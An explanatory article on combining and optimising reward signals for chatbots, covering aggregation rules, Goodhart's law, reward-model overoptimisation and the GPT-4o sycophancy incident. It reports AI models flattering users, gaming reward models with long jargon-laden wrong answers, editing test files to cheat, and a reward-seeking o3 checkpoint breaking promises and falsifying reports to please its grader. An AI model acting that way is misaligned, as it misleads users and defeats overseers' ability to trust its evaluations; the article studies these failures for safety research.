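Votes and tallies ignore how far each score was above or below the threshold. A weighted sum keeps that information by multiplying each score by a weight and adding up the results. Developers often use weighted sums to train chatbots, because training needs a single reward for each answer and they want answers to meet several goals, such as being helpful and harmless. The weakness is that a high score on one goal can make up for a failing score on another, even when both scores are correct.

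Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to clear a blocked drain. Answer A is thorough, but one of its steps produces toxic gas by mixing two cleaning products. Answer B is short and safe. One reward model scores the answers for helpfulness and another scores them for harmlessness, and an acceptable reference answer scores zero on both. A gets 4 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, and B gets 0.4 for each. The unweighted sum is 1.0 for A and 0.8 for B, so training on it favours A despite the dangerous step.

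Both reward models' scores are correct. On the Bradley–Terry scale, A's scores mean people would prefer it to the reference 98% of the time for helpfulness and 5% of the time for harmlessness. For B, both figures are 60%.

A larger weight on harmlessness makes it harder for helpfulness to offset harm, but doesn't prevent it. If harmlessness counts double, A gets −2.0 and B gets 1.2, but an answer as harmful as A would still beat B if its helpfulness were above 7.2. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests giving safety twice the weight of helpfulness, but warns that helpfulness can outweigh safety in any weighted sum.

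Less important goals can offset safety too. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains AI agents to use tools safely, with a reward that includes up to 3 points for safe and appropriate behaviour and up to 2 for correct formatting. An agent that gets 1 point for safety and 2 for formatting therefore has the same total as one that gets 3 for safety and none for formatting. This may not matter for long, because agents probably learn the format quickly, and once every answer gets the same formatting score, that score can't offset differences in safety. The reward also has a length penalty, which takes 2 points off a turn of 1,200 tokens, so a long, careful turn could score lower than a shorter, less safe one.

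### A sum that works like "and"

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a sum that rewards answers for being good on every goal at once. The derivation has four steps:

1. An answer is "good" on a goal if people would prefer it to the reference answer. If r is its score measured from the reference, the probability of this is σ(r).
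2. The trained model should give each answer with its old probability multiplied by the chance that the answer is good on every goal.
3. Standard training maximises reward while penalising the model for moving away from its original version. If it succeeds fully, it multiplies each answer's probability by exp(u/γ), where u is the reward and γ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales. With γ = 1, the right reward is therefore the logarithm of the chance in step 2.
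4. If the judgements on different goals are independent, that chance is a product, and its logarithm is a sum.

For a helpfulness score h and a harmlessness score s, the reward is

u = ln σ(h) + ln σ(s)

Answer A gets −0.02 − 3.05 = −3.07. Answer B gets about −0.51 for each goal, or −1.03 in total, so B wins. These totals convert back to a 5% chance that A is good on both goals and a 36% chance that B is.

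σ never exceeds 1, so its logarithm never exceeds 0. Making A more helpful could add at most 0.02 to its total, which is not enough to raise it to B's. Below the reference level the curve is almost a straight line, and each further point of harm lowers the total by nearly a full point.

Because of that straight part, the rule also behaves much like an ordinary sum when both scores are poor. An answer with 0 for helpfulness and −5 for harmlessness gets −5.70, which beats the −6.10 of an answer with −3 for both. The more harmful answer is slightly more likely to be good on both goals (0.33% against 0.22%), but an operator who cares mainly about harm would not want it to win.

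The independence assumption can fail when the same detail makes an answer both useful and dangerous. If 60% of people would call an answer good on each goal, the formula gives 36% as the share who would call it good on both, but the actual share could be anything from 20% to 60%.

Wang and colleagues tested the rule with Anthropic's public collection of human comparisons, which has about 44,000 on helpfulness and 42,000 on harmlessness. They trained a small reward model for each goal and used the combined reward to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2. For comparison, they tried plain sums with nine weights and kept the best. An answer counted as a success if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the original model's median on both goals.

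The log-sigmoid sum did clearly better. It also did better when the team picked the best of up to 191 answers instead of training, so its advantage doesn't depend on how training unfolds. The gap grew after heavy training, partly because a capped reward leaves less to gain from exploiting a reward model's mistakes. Success was measured as being "good on both goals", which suits the log-sigmoid sum because Wang and colleagues derived it for that purpose. The larger reward model was also trained on the same comparisons as the smaller ones, so it may share some of their errors.

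The reference level matters as much as the curve. In a test on helpfulness alone, a log-sigmoid that used the same reference for every prompt did worse than the raw reward.

### A penalty borrowed from economics

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, used a different curve, taken from economics. The Inada conditions describe how a person's satisfaction depends on how much they have of a good such as bread. More bread always helps, but each extra loaf helps less than the one before. Another loaf adds almost no satisfaction for someone with endless bread and an enormous amount for someone with none. By analogy, a reward should rise steeply while an answer is unacceptable and flatten out once the answer is good enough.

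The tested version changes a harmlessness score s to ln(s + 1) when it is above zero and to 2s when it is below, and leaves helpfulness unchanged. Answer A then gets 4 − 6 = −2, and B gets 0.4 + 0.34 = 0.74. The formula follows the Inada conditions only loosely, because its slope below zero is 2 rather than nearly infinite. A high enough helpfulness score can still offset a negative harmlessness score.

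Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on the same Anthropic data, once with this reward and once with a plain sum. A larger Gemma model then compared the two versions' answers. On harmlessness, the version trained with the new reward won about 34% of comparisons, lost 11% and tied 55%, so it won 75% of the comparisons that had a winner. On helpfulness, it won 52% of the comparisons that had a winner.

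The team also tested the formula with each half switched off in turn. The table shows how often each version was preferred to the plain sum, counting a tie as half a win.

| Harmlessness below zero | Harmlessness above zero | Preferred for harmlessness | Preferred for helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | Logarithm | 61% | 52% |
| Unchanged | Logarithm | 57% | 27% |
| Doubled | Unchanged | 57% | 59% |

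Doubling the penalty for harm, without any flattening, did about as well overall as the full formula. The experiment is therefore better evidence for an extra penalty on harm than for the economic theory. The model in the middle row became so evasive that its helpfulness collapsed, which is strange because a flatter reward for harmlessness should make a model less cautious. Training may have been unstable, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues say the results are somewhat sensitive to the settings.

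The plain sum was also a weak baseline. When asked what makes up a culture besides food, the model trained on it praised the question and then said repeatedly that it was not a doctor. The comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, a plain sum with more weight on harmlessness.

### Minimums, products and penalties

A minimum rule uses each answer's lowest score as its reward, so A gets −3 and B gets 0.4. A high score can no longer offset a low one, but the rule also ignores every score except the lowest. An answer with 10 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness gets the same reward as B, so training doesn't favour it over B. The scores also have to share a scale, which separately trained reward models don't guarantee. With many goals, one mistakenly low score decides the reward, much as one false alarm decides the result when a detector takes the maximum over a long text.

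*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 by multiplying the scores instead of adding them. Each answer gets a helpfulness score and a safety score between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. An answer with a severe or definite violation gets a safety score of 0, so it gets no reward, however helpful it is. A refusal can still get a good reward if it offers useful alternatives.

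The log-sigmoid sum is the logarithm of a product, so it is closely related to multiplying the scores. Multiplication still lets a good score partly offset a bad one in borderline cases. For example, a fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.5 gets 0.5 overall, which beats the 0.45 for a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.45.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. One learned either to comply or to refuse, and the other learned with the product of the scores. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, the second version was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe otherwise. Its safe answers to malicious prompts were over a point more helpful on a four-point scale. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers rated 90% of its answers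 safe, against 87% for the other version. These results are good for the method as a whole, but they don't show how much of the gain came from multiplying, because the two versions also learned from different example answers and neither used a sum.

Another option is to keep the sum and add a veto. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) adds up scores for safety and compliance, but gives a total of 0 to any answer in which the model invents safety rules that it was supposed to look up. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends a more gradual version, which subtracts a large penalty for each point the safety score falls below a set minimum.

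The table applies these rules to the drain example. The last column gives the helpfulness score A would need to beat B if A's harmlessness stayed at −3.

| Rule | A | B | Helpfulness A would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1.0 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| Sum, harmlessness counted twice | −2.0 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| Inada-style, harmlessness only | −2.0 | 0.74 | 6.7 |
| Inada-style, both scores | −4.4 | 0.67 | about 790 |
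| Helpfulness minus 10 per point of harmlessness below 0 | −26 | 0.4 | 30.4 |
| Log-sigmoid sum | −3.07 | −1.03 | no score is enough |
| Minimum | −3.0 | 0.4 | no score is enough |

### Constraints that hold only on average

A developer can keep the goals separate by setting a hard limit on harm and maximising helpfulness within it. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, trains a separate cost model whose score is positive for unsafe answers, and requires the average score to be zero or less.

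That average can bring the offsetting back, because a very safe answer to one user can make up for a dangerous answer to another. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model with two answers, one with a cost of −10 and one with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the constraint although half of its answers are unsafe.

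Their alternative counts every negative cost as zero, so an answer can't earn credit by being extra safe. They tested it on Alpaca-7B, an open model:

| Version | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| Peng and colleagues' method | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |

The Safe RLHF model met its constraint by a wide margin, yet the same cost model classified 9% of its answers as unsafe. The new method cut this to 4%. According to the reward model, it also made the model more helpful, whereas Safe RLHF made it less helpful. GPT-4 judged mostly different prompts, so the last two columns aren't directly comparable, but GPT-4's lower figures are a reminder that the constraint applies to the cost model's scores, not to harm itself.

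Even the new method didn't make every answer safe, a goal that Peng and colleagues call notoriously difficult, if not impossible. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps a constraint on the average, on the grounds that with a limit on every answer, the worst violation would dominate training and make it brittle. A limit on every answer also makes the chatbot less helpful when the cost model wrongly marks a useful, harmless answer as unsafe, because the chatbot has to give that answer up.

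*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses a different weakness of Safe RLHF, which doesn't guarantee that the finished model will meet its constraint. The paper offers a statistical guarantee, but the constraint is still on expected harm, so safe answers can offset unsafe ones.

### Equal weights, unequal influence

Lu and Jiang (2026) prove in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* that a small training step improves performance on a goal if that goal's score has a positive covariance with the combined score across the model's current answers, and worsens it if the covariance is negative. The weights in the sum therefore don't determine how much each goal influences training.

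Suppose the scores for a model's answers have a standard deviation of 3 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness. More helpful answers tend to be less harmless, with a correlation of −2/3, so the covariance between the two scores is −2. If the scores are added with equal weights, the covariance between harmlessness and the sum is 1 − 2 = −1, so training on the sum makes the model more harmful. If the developer first rescales both scores to a standard deviation of 1, that covariance becomes 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, and harmlessness improves. But if all the answers are about equally safe, rescaling magnifies trivial differences between them.

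Lu and Jiang also tested nine existing ways of combining goals, including a plain weighted sum, a rule close to taking the minimum and a constraint method. In their main test, they trained small models to solve mathematics problems accurately, briefly and clearly. One Qwen2.5 model ended with 54% accuracy when accuracy was the only goal, and 36% when a plain sum also rewarded brevity and clarity. On a news task, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. The shorter summaries were more faithful to the article, presumably because they had little room for error, but they covered almost none of it.

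Changing the rule did not reliably prevent this. On both small Qwen2.5 models, accuracy fell from its peak under nearly every method. The minimum-like rule and the constraint method kept the most accuracy on one of them, 44%, but produced answers three to four times as long as those from Lu and Jiang's method. On a small Qwen3 model, only the plain sum sacrificed one goal for another. A developer therefore can't choose a rule from theory alone and has to track each goal separately during training. The covariance result isn't enough either, because it describes a single step and gave almost no warning of the collapse in the summaries.

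### How the GPT-4o update learned to flatter

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it very sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

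OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains each model on many reward signals, whose relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The sycophantic update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

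OpenAI has not published the weights, so the numbers below only illustrate how this can happen. A user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan, and the model can be frank or flattering.

| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward | 2 | 0 |
| Reward from user ratings | 0 | 3 |
| Sum with weights of 90% and 10% | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Sum with weights of 50% and 50% | 1.0 | 1.5 |

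The flattering answer gets the higher weighted sum once the primary reward's weight falls below 60%, although the primary reward still scores the frank answer higher by the same margin. The reward from ratings may also correctly predict which answer the user will like.

The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) supports this account, reporting that OpenAI's teams concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Lambert (2025), writing from outside the company in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, argues that the new reward was probably too easy to exploit, because training on several rewards will optimize the model for the simplest one. The new reward may not be the whole explanation, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic and that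 Altman acknowledged problems with the last couple of updates.

### How the update passed its release review

Training produced a sycophantic model, but OpenAI still had to decide whether to release it. This decision also combined several kinds of evidence, but by human judgement instead of a formula. The automated evaluations generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users and compare the results, people seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

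The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they seemed because they partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model had just been trained on ratings of that kind. If the model had learned to win approval by flattery, that fault would itself improve its results. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so the only evidence against the update was a subjective impression with no score attached. Lambert thinks that researchers instinctively trust what they can measure over a gut feeling, and that having so many measurements makes it easy to believe they cover everything.

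Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. If the employees are right, the testers had identified the fault, but good results elsewhere outweighed it.

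OpenAI changed both steps. For training, it promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to refine its techniques to steer the model away from flattery. When OpenAI trained GPT-5, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. Sycophancy therefore affects the reward directly, but how much it matters still depends on the other signals.

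OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned a trial phase for volunteers. Some safety tests, mostly for direct harm by malicious users, could already block a release whatever the other results. OpenAI committed to letting problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality block a release too, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B tests look good. A strong result with users should then no longer offset a serious problem with behaviour. However, a vague and mistaken impression can now delay a good update, and OpenAI didn't specify in its account how strong a tester's doubts must be to stop one.

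## What happens when a system is optimised for a score

When OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' ratings, the training rewarded flattery as well as good answers. Any imperfect score carries this risk. A score can follow the target behaviour closely on ordinary data and stop doing so once a system selects for high scores, because selection favours any output that scores well, including those the scorer rates too highly by mistake.

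*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a chatbot has three possible answers to a prompt. Each answer's score is 60% true quality and 40% a feature unrelated to quality.

| Answer | How often the chatbot gives it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

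On the chatbot's ordinary output, the score correlates strongly with quality (0.88). But the bad answer scores highest of the three because it has so much of the irrelevant feature. It does little harm only because the chatbot rarely gives it.

A simple way to optimise for a score is best-of-n selection, in which the system generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With the numbers above, the results are:

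| Answers generated | Average score | Average quality | Bad answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 8% |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 28% |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 87% |

When the system chooses from four answers, it mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. When it chooses from a hundred, the bad answer usually appears at least once, and the system picks it whenever it appears. The average score rises with each row of the table, so it doesn't show that quality has collapsed.

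### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

Regressional Goodhart can arise from random error alone. If a developer tests 20 versions of a chatbot on a noisy safety benchmark and releases the one that scores best, that version is probably less safe than its score implies, because choosing the highest score favours versions whose scores were raised by chance.

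In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a range where the old relationship between score and value no longer holds. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a reward model trained only on answers of ordinary length, where the longer answers are better. The reward model learns to reward length, and a model trained on its scores then produces answers so long that the extra length adds nothing.

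Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a feature that is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. On a forum, polite posts may rarely be threats because angry people rarely write politely. If the platform prompts users to reword rude posts, toxicity scores will fall, but a user who was threatening a neighbour may make the same threat in polite language.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with different aims. Once spammers work out which words a filter penalises, they stop using them, so the absence of those words is no longer evidence that a message is harmless.

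### How much of a high score is error

The regressional form has an exact solution in a simple case. Let a score be S = V + E, where V is the true value and E is the error. The two are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected true value of an item that scores 3 follows in three steps:

1. V and E add up to 3, so their expected values, given the score, also add up to 3.
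2. V and E have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so their expected values must be equal.
3. Each is therefore 1.5.

Half of the item's apparent advantage is error. When the variances differ, the expected true value is

S × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E))

An item that scores 3 has an expected true value of 2.4 if the variance of the error is a quarter of the variance of the true value, and 0.6 if it is four times the variance of the true value.

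This effect occurs with every inexact score, but it is mild. The expected value still rises with the score, so someone who always picks the highest-scoring option gets more value than they would by picking at random, though less than the score indicates.

That reassurance depends on how the errors are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution, large errors are extremely rare, so a very high score nearly always requires a high true value too. Some error distributions are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are uncommon but still far more likely than under a normal distribution. A reward model might have such errors if an odd string of symbols occasionally produces an extremely high score. The table compares normal error with error from the Cauchy distribution, a standard heavy-tailed distribution, when the true value is normally distributed in both cases.

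| Score | Expected value, normal error | Expected value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

With heavy-tailed error, selecting the items with the highest scores yields values close to 0, the average for all items. A score of 10 can come from different combinations of value and error. With normal error, a value of 5 plus an error of 5 is about 72 billion times as likely as a value of 0 plus an error of 10. With Cauchy error, a value of 0 plus an error of 10 is about 70,000 times as likely as a value of 5 plus an error of 5, so nearly everything at the top of the ranking is an ordinary item with a very large error.

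One objection is that error is rarely independent of value. A human expert may judge ordinary research proposals well but still be misled by one that a very capable system has written to persuade. That error comes from the kind of proposal rather than from random noise, and selecting proposals for approval favours that kind.

Errors that depend on an answer's true value can also do damage where the model with independent errors predicts none. Suppose a judge's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2 on middling answers, those with a true value between −1 and 1, and the judge makes no errors on any others. An answer that scores 10 then has an expected true value of about 0.56. If errors had the same distribution on every answer, the expected true value would be 2. Judging outstanding answers perfectly makes the top of the ranking worse, because outstanding answers no longer get lucky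 boosts while middling ones still do. The formulas therefore show what can go wrong, but a developer can't use them to declare a score safe without knowing how its errors depend on what is being scored.

### The rise and fall of the reference reward

Unlike best-of-n selection, which leaves the language model unchanged, reinforcement learning makes it more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. After many rounds of training, the language model may regularly give answers that it would almost never have given at the start.

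Researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far a model has moved. It is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new model's answers. For best-of-n selection, the divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.19 for two answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000.

Gao and colleagues measured how answer quality changes during optimisation. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This reference model labelled 100,000 comparisons between answers, and the team used most of them to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the reference model.

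The proxy reward kept rising. The reference reward rose at first, reached a peak and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the reference reward R well:

- best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. For best-of-n selection, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The team chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it also held when they tested it up to 60,000.

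Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its reference reward peaked at almost the same distance.

Independent, normally distributed error can't explain the fall, because with such error a higher proxy score always means a higher expected value. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which training moves the answers away from those the proxy learned from. Their reference was itself a reward model, so the study measures how far the proxy departs from the reference but not how far the reference departs from what people want.

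### What later experiments confirmed and revised

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. The formula that described the pattern in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Longer answers can win comparisons without having better content, but correcting for length did not remove the problem.

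This divergence also occurs when a language model grades each answer using a rubric, a list of written criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model on a separate medical benchmark. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen to about 28% by step 600, while the score from GPT-4o mini rose to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell 21.5 points from its peak.

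A judge that is too generous by a fixed amount could not produce curves that move in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's own errors might have changed as the model's answers changed, but the answers had also become more uniform and template-like, which supports their interpretation.

How optimisation affects quality depends on the errors in the score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score with a constant error still ranks answers in the correct order, so best-of-n selection on it does no harm. The paper cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, in which quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the errors relate to what the optimiser favours.

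The accuracy of a legal model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) seems to have declined almost from the start of training. On 84 test questions, it was 50% at step 15, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, while the proxy reward rose. Over the full run of 476 steps, accuracy on a larger test set fell by 43 percentage points: 141 answers went from right to wrong and 4 went from wrong to right. The answers grew by 86 words on average and gained citations and legal jargon. An index of how confident and lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98, close to its maximum.

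Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how much more optimisation a larger set of comparisons makes safe. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

√min(ln M, K)

Training can be modelled as picking the best of many candidates whose true rewards follow a bell curve. The best of n such candidates is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons cover at most 2M candidates and give no information about the rest, so the data can't support a gain above roughly √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations. A KL limit of K caps the gain at √(2K). The two caps match when K is about ln 2M, so the KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Training risks over-optimisation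 if the limit is higher than this and wastes data if it is lower.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reference model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted the peak rewards closely (for the smallest proxy without label noise, R² was 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit). If the gain is exactly proportional to √ln M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%. The slow growth is more certain than the exact formula, because plain ln M fitted that proxy almost as well, with an R² of 0.990. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model, so they don't show that the rule holds for full reinforcement learning.

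### Reducing toxicity by optimising a toxicity score

A safety score can also be the target of optimisation. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tried three methods to make a language model less toxic. They removed training documents that Perspective API scored as toxic. They filtered the model's output with a second classifier, generating up to four continuations of each prompt and keeping the first that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. They also used a small classifier to steer the model's internal state away from toxic text during generation.

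The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

| Version | Toxic prompts | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 87% | 44% |
| Strictest filter on training data | 41% | 17% |
| Filter on output | 31% | 5% |
| Both filters | 8% | 1% |

The best combinations cut these rates about 6-fold for toxic prompts and 17-fold for the others, compared with the best earlier method. Human raters agreed that the filtered models were less toxic, so the improvement was real. But once toxicity was low, the raters often disagreed with the remaining high scores. This disagreement is expected given the lower base rate of toxicity, and it means that lowering the score further may achieve little.

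The filtered models also became worse at predicting ordinary text, disproportionately so for texts about marginalised groups and texts in their dialects. The strictest filter kept only 22% of the training documents. A classifier that over-flags identity terms and dialect removes harmless documents that contain them, so the language model learns less about those groups. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) also found that detoxified models wrote worse continuations of prompts in African American English, and that the detoxification methods steered them away from mentioning minorities.

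The toxicity score can't detect this loss. A model that never writes about gay people produces no text about them that could be scored as toxic, so avoiding the subject counts as a success.

### Models that respond to what the grader rewards

Nothing in these experiments suggests that the language model represented the process that scored it. A more capable model may learn that its answers are graded and adjust them to what it has learned about the grader. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect, because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developer's intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

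Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents stated that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents stated the reverse. The documents described only these preferences, not how an AI model behaves, so they contained no conduct to imitate. The researchers used training rather than the simpler method of putting the claims in the prompt because a capable model might have recognised prompted claims as a test.

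Both sets of documents had to mention leadership as well as the grader. In earlier trials that gave only one party's preferences, models inferred that everyone else shared them, so a change in behaviour could have been an attempt to please any party.

The team applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of training, called checkpoints. These came from a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with each figure based on about 300 trials.

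| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result. The late checkpoint's 9% would look good in an honesty evaluation, but the model's honesty depended heavily on which behaviour the documents said the grader rewarded.

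Højmark and colleagues tested whether later checkpoints simply absorb documents better. They set every pair of four authorities against each other over harmless coding habits, such as using single or double quotation marks. The authorities were the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Across four checkpoints and 14 sets of coding tasks, the average tendency to side with the grader grew during training. Results changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, although better absorption should have affected those as well.

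The method also gave sensible results on models with known habits. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests by editing the test files. The average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style was 86 percentage points for the trained gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original model, and 15 points for the trained Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 for the original. The results were less clear for a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

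The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, mostly on short coding tasks. It is weak evidence about the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training. Training on the documents can also have side effects. At the early checkpoint, training on either set reduced promise-breaking well below its original level, probably because the documents mention honesty so often. Comparing the copies with each other removes much of that effect, so the growth from 16 points to 78 is hard to dismiss.

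Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart and warned that their curves might not hold for models capable of it. Højmark's late checkpoint could act on information about the grader even when this conflicted with what the developer wanted, which is one of the abilities adversarial Goodhart requires. More generally, training against a monitor can lower the monitor's score without removing the behaviour it is meant to detect.

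### Stopping early, staying close and asking again

The most direct remedy is to stop optimising before quality falls. In the medical rubric experiment, that meant stopping near step 240 instead of step 600. To find this point, the developer needs a better measure than the training score, and better measures are expensive. Claude cost 20 times as much per word as the training judge, so Yang and colleagues used it only every 20 steps. Some harms have no better measure, and others appear only months later.

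Another remedy is the usual penalty proportional to the model's KL divergence from the original model, which keeps the answers where the reward model is more reliable. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not produce a better model at any given KL divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

KL divergence is also a poor guide to harm when the reward model's error is heavy-tailed. Suppose a model gives a certain nonsensical answer once in a billion times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 1,000. Raising that answer's frequency to 1% adds 10 to the average reward. The KL divergence is only 0.15, less than the 0.19 allowed for picking the better of two answers, so an ordinary KL penalty would hardly discourage it. The legal model in *Better Call Reward* also got much worse at a low divergence,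 although the cause may differ. Its accuracy had dropped to 33% by step 45, when the measured divergence was about 0.007.

A third option is to collect new labels on the answers that the model now gives and retrain the reward model on them. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds with a fresh reward model each time adds

β × d × ln k

to the final reference reward. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, while going from ten to eleven adds only 0.10βd. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which nobody has shown for long sequences. New labels also can't correct a fault that the labellers share. If people approve of answers that only look right, asking them again will produce more approval of the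 same answers.

Yang and colleagues tried a method that needs fewer resources. They left out a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step so that no single trick earned a reward every time. This improved Claude's average score late in training by up to 7 points on the science benchmark and 3 on the medical one. But the method can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric, and on science the 8-billion-parameter model still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria left out, compared with 21.5 without the change.

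None of these remedies is designed for reward-seeking. When a model has learned the wrong goal, developers usually train it on more varied situations, in which that goal earns a lower reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may fail against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly anticipates each new grader will also get a high reward in the new situations.

### Are proxies themselves at fault?

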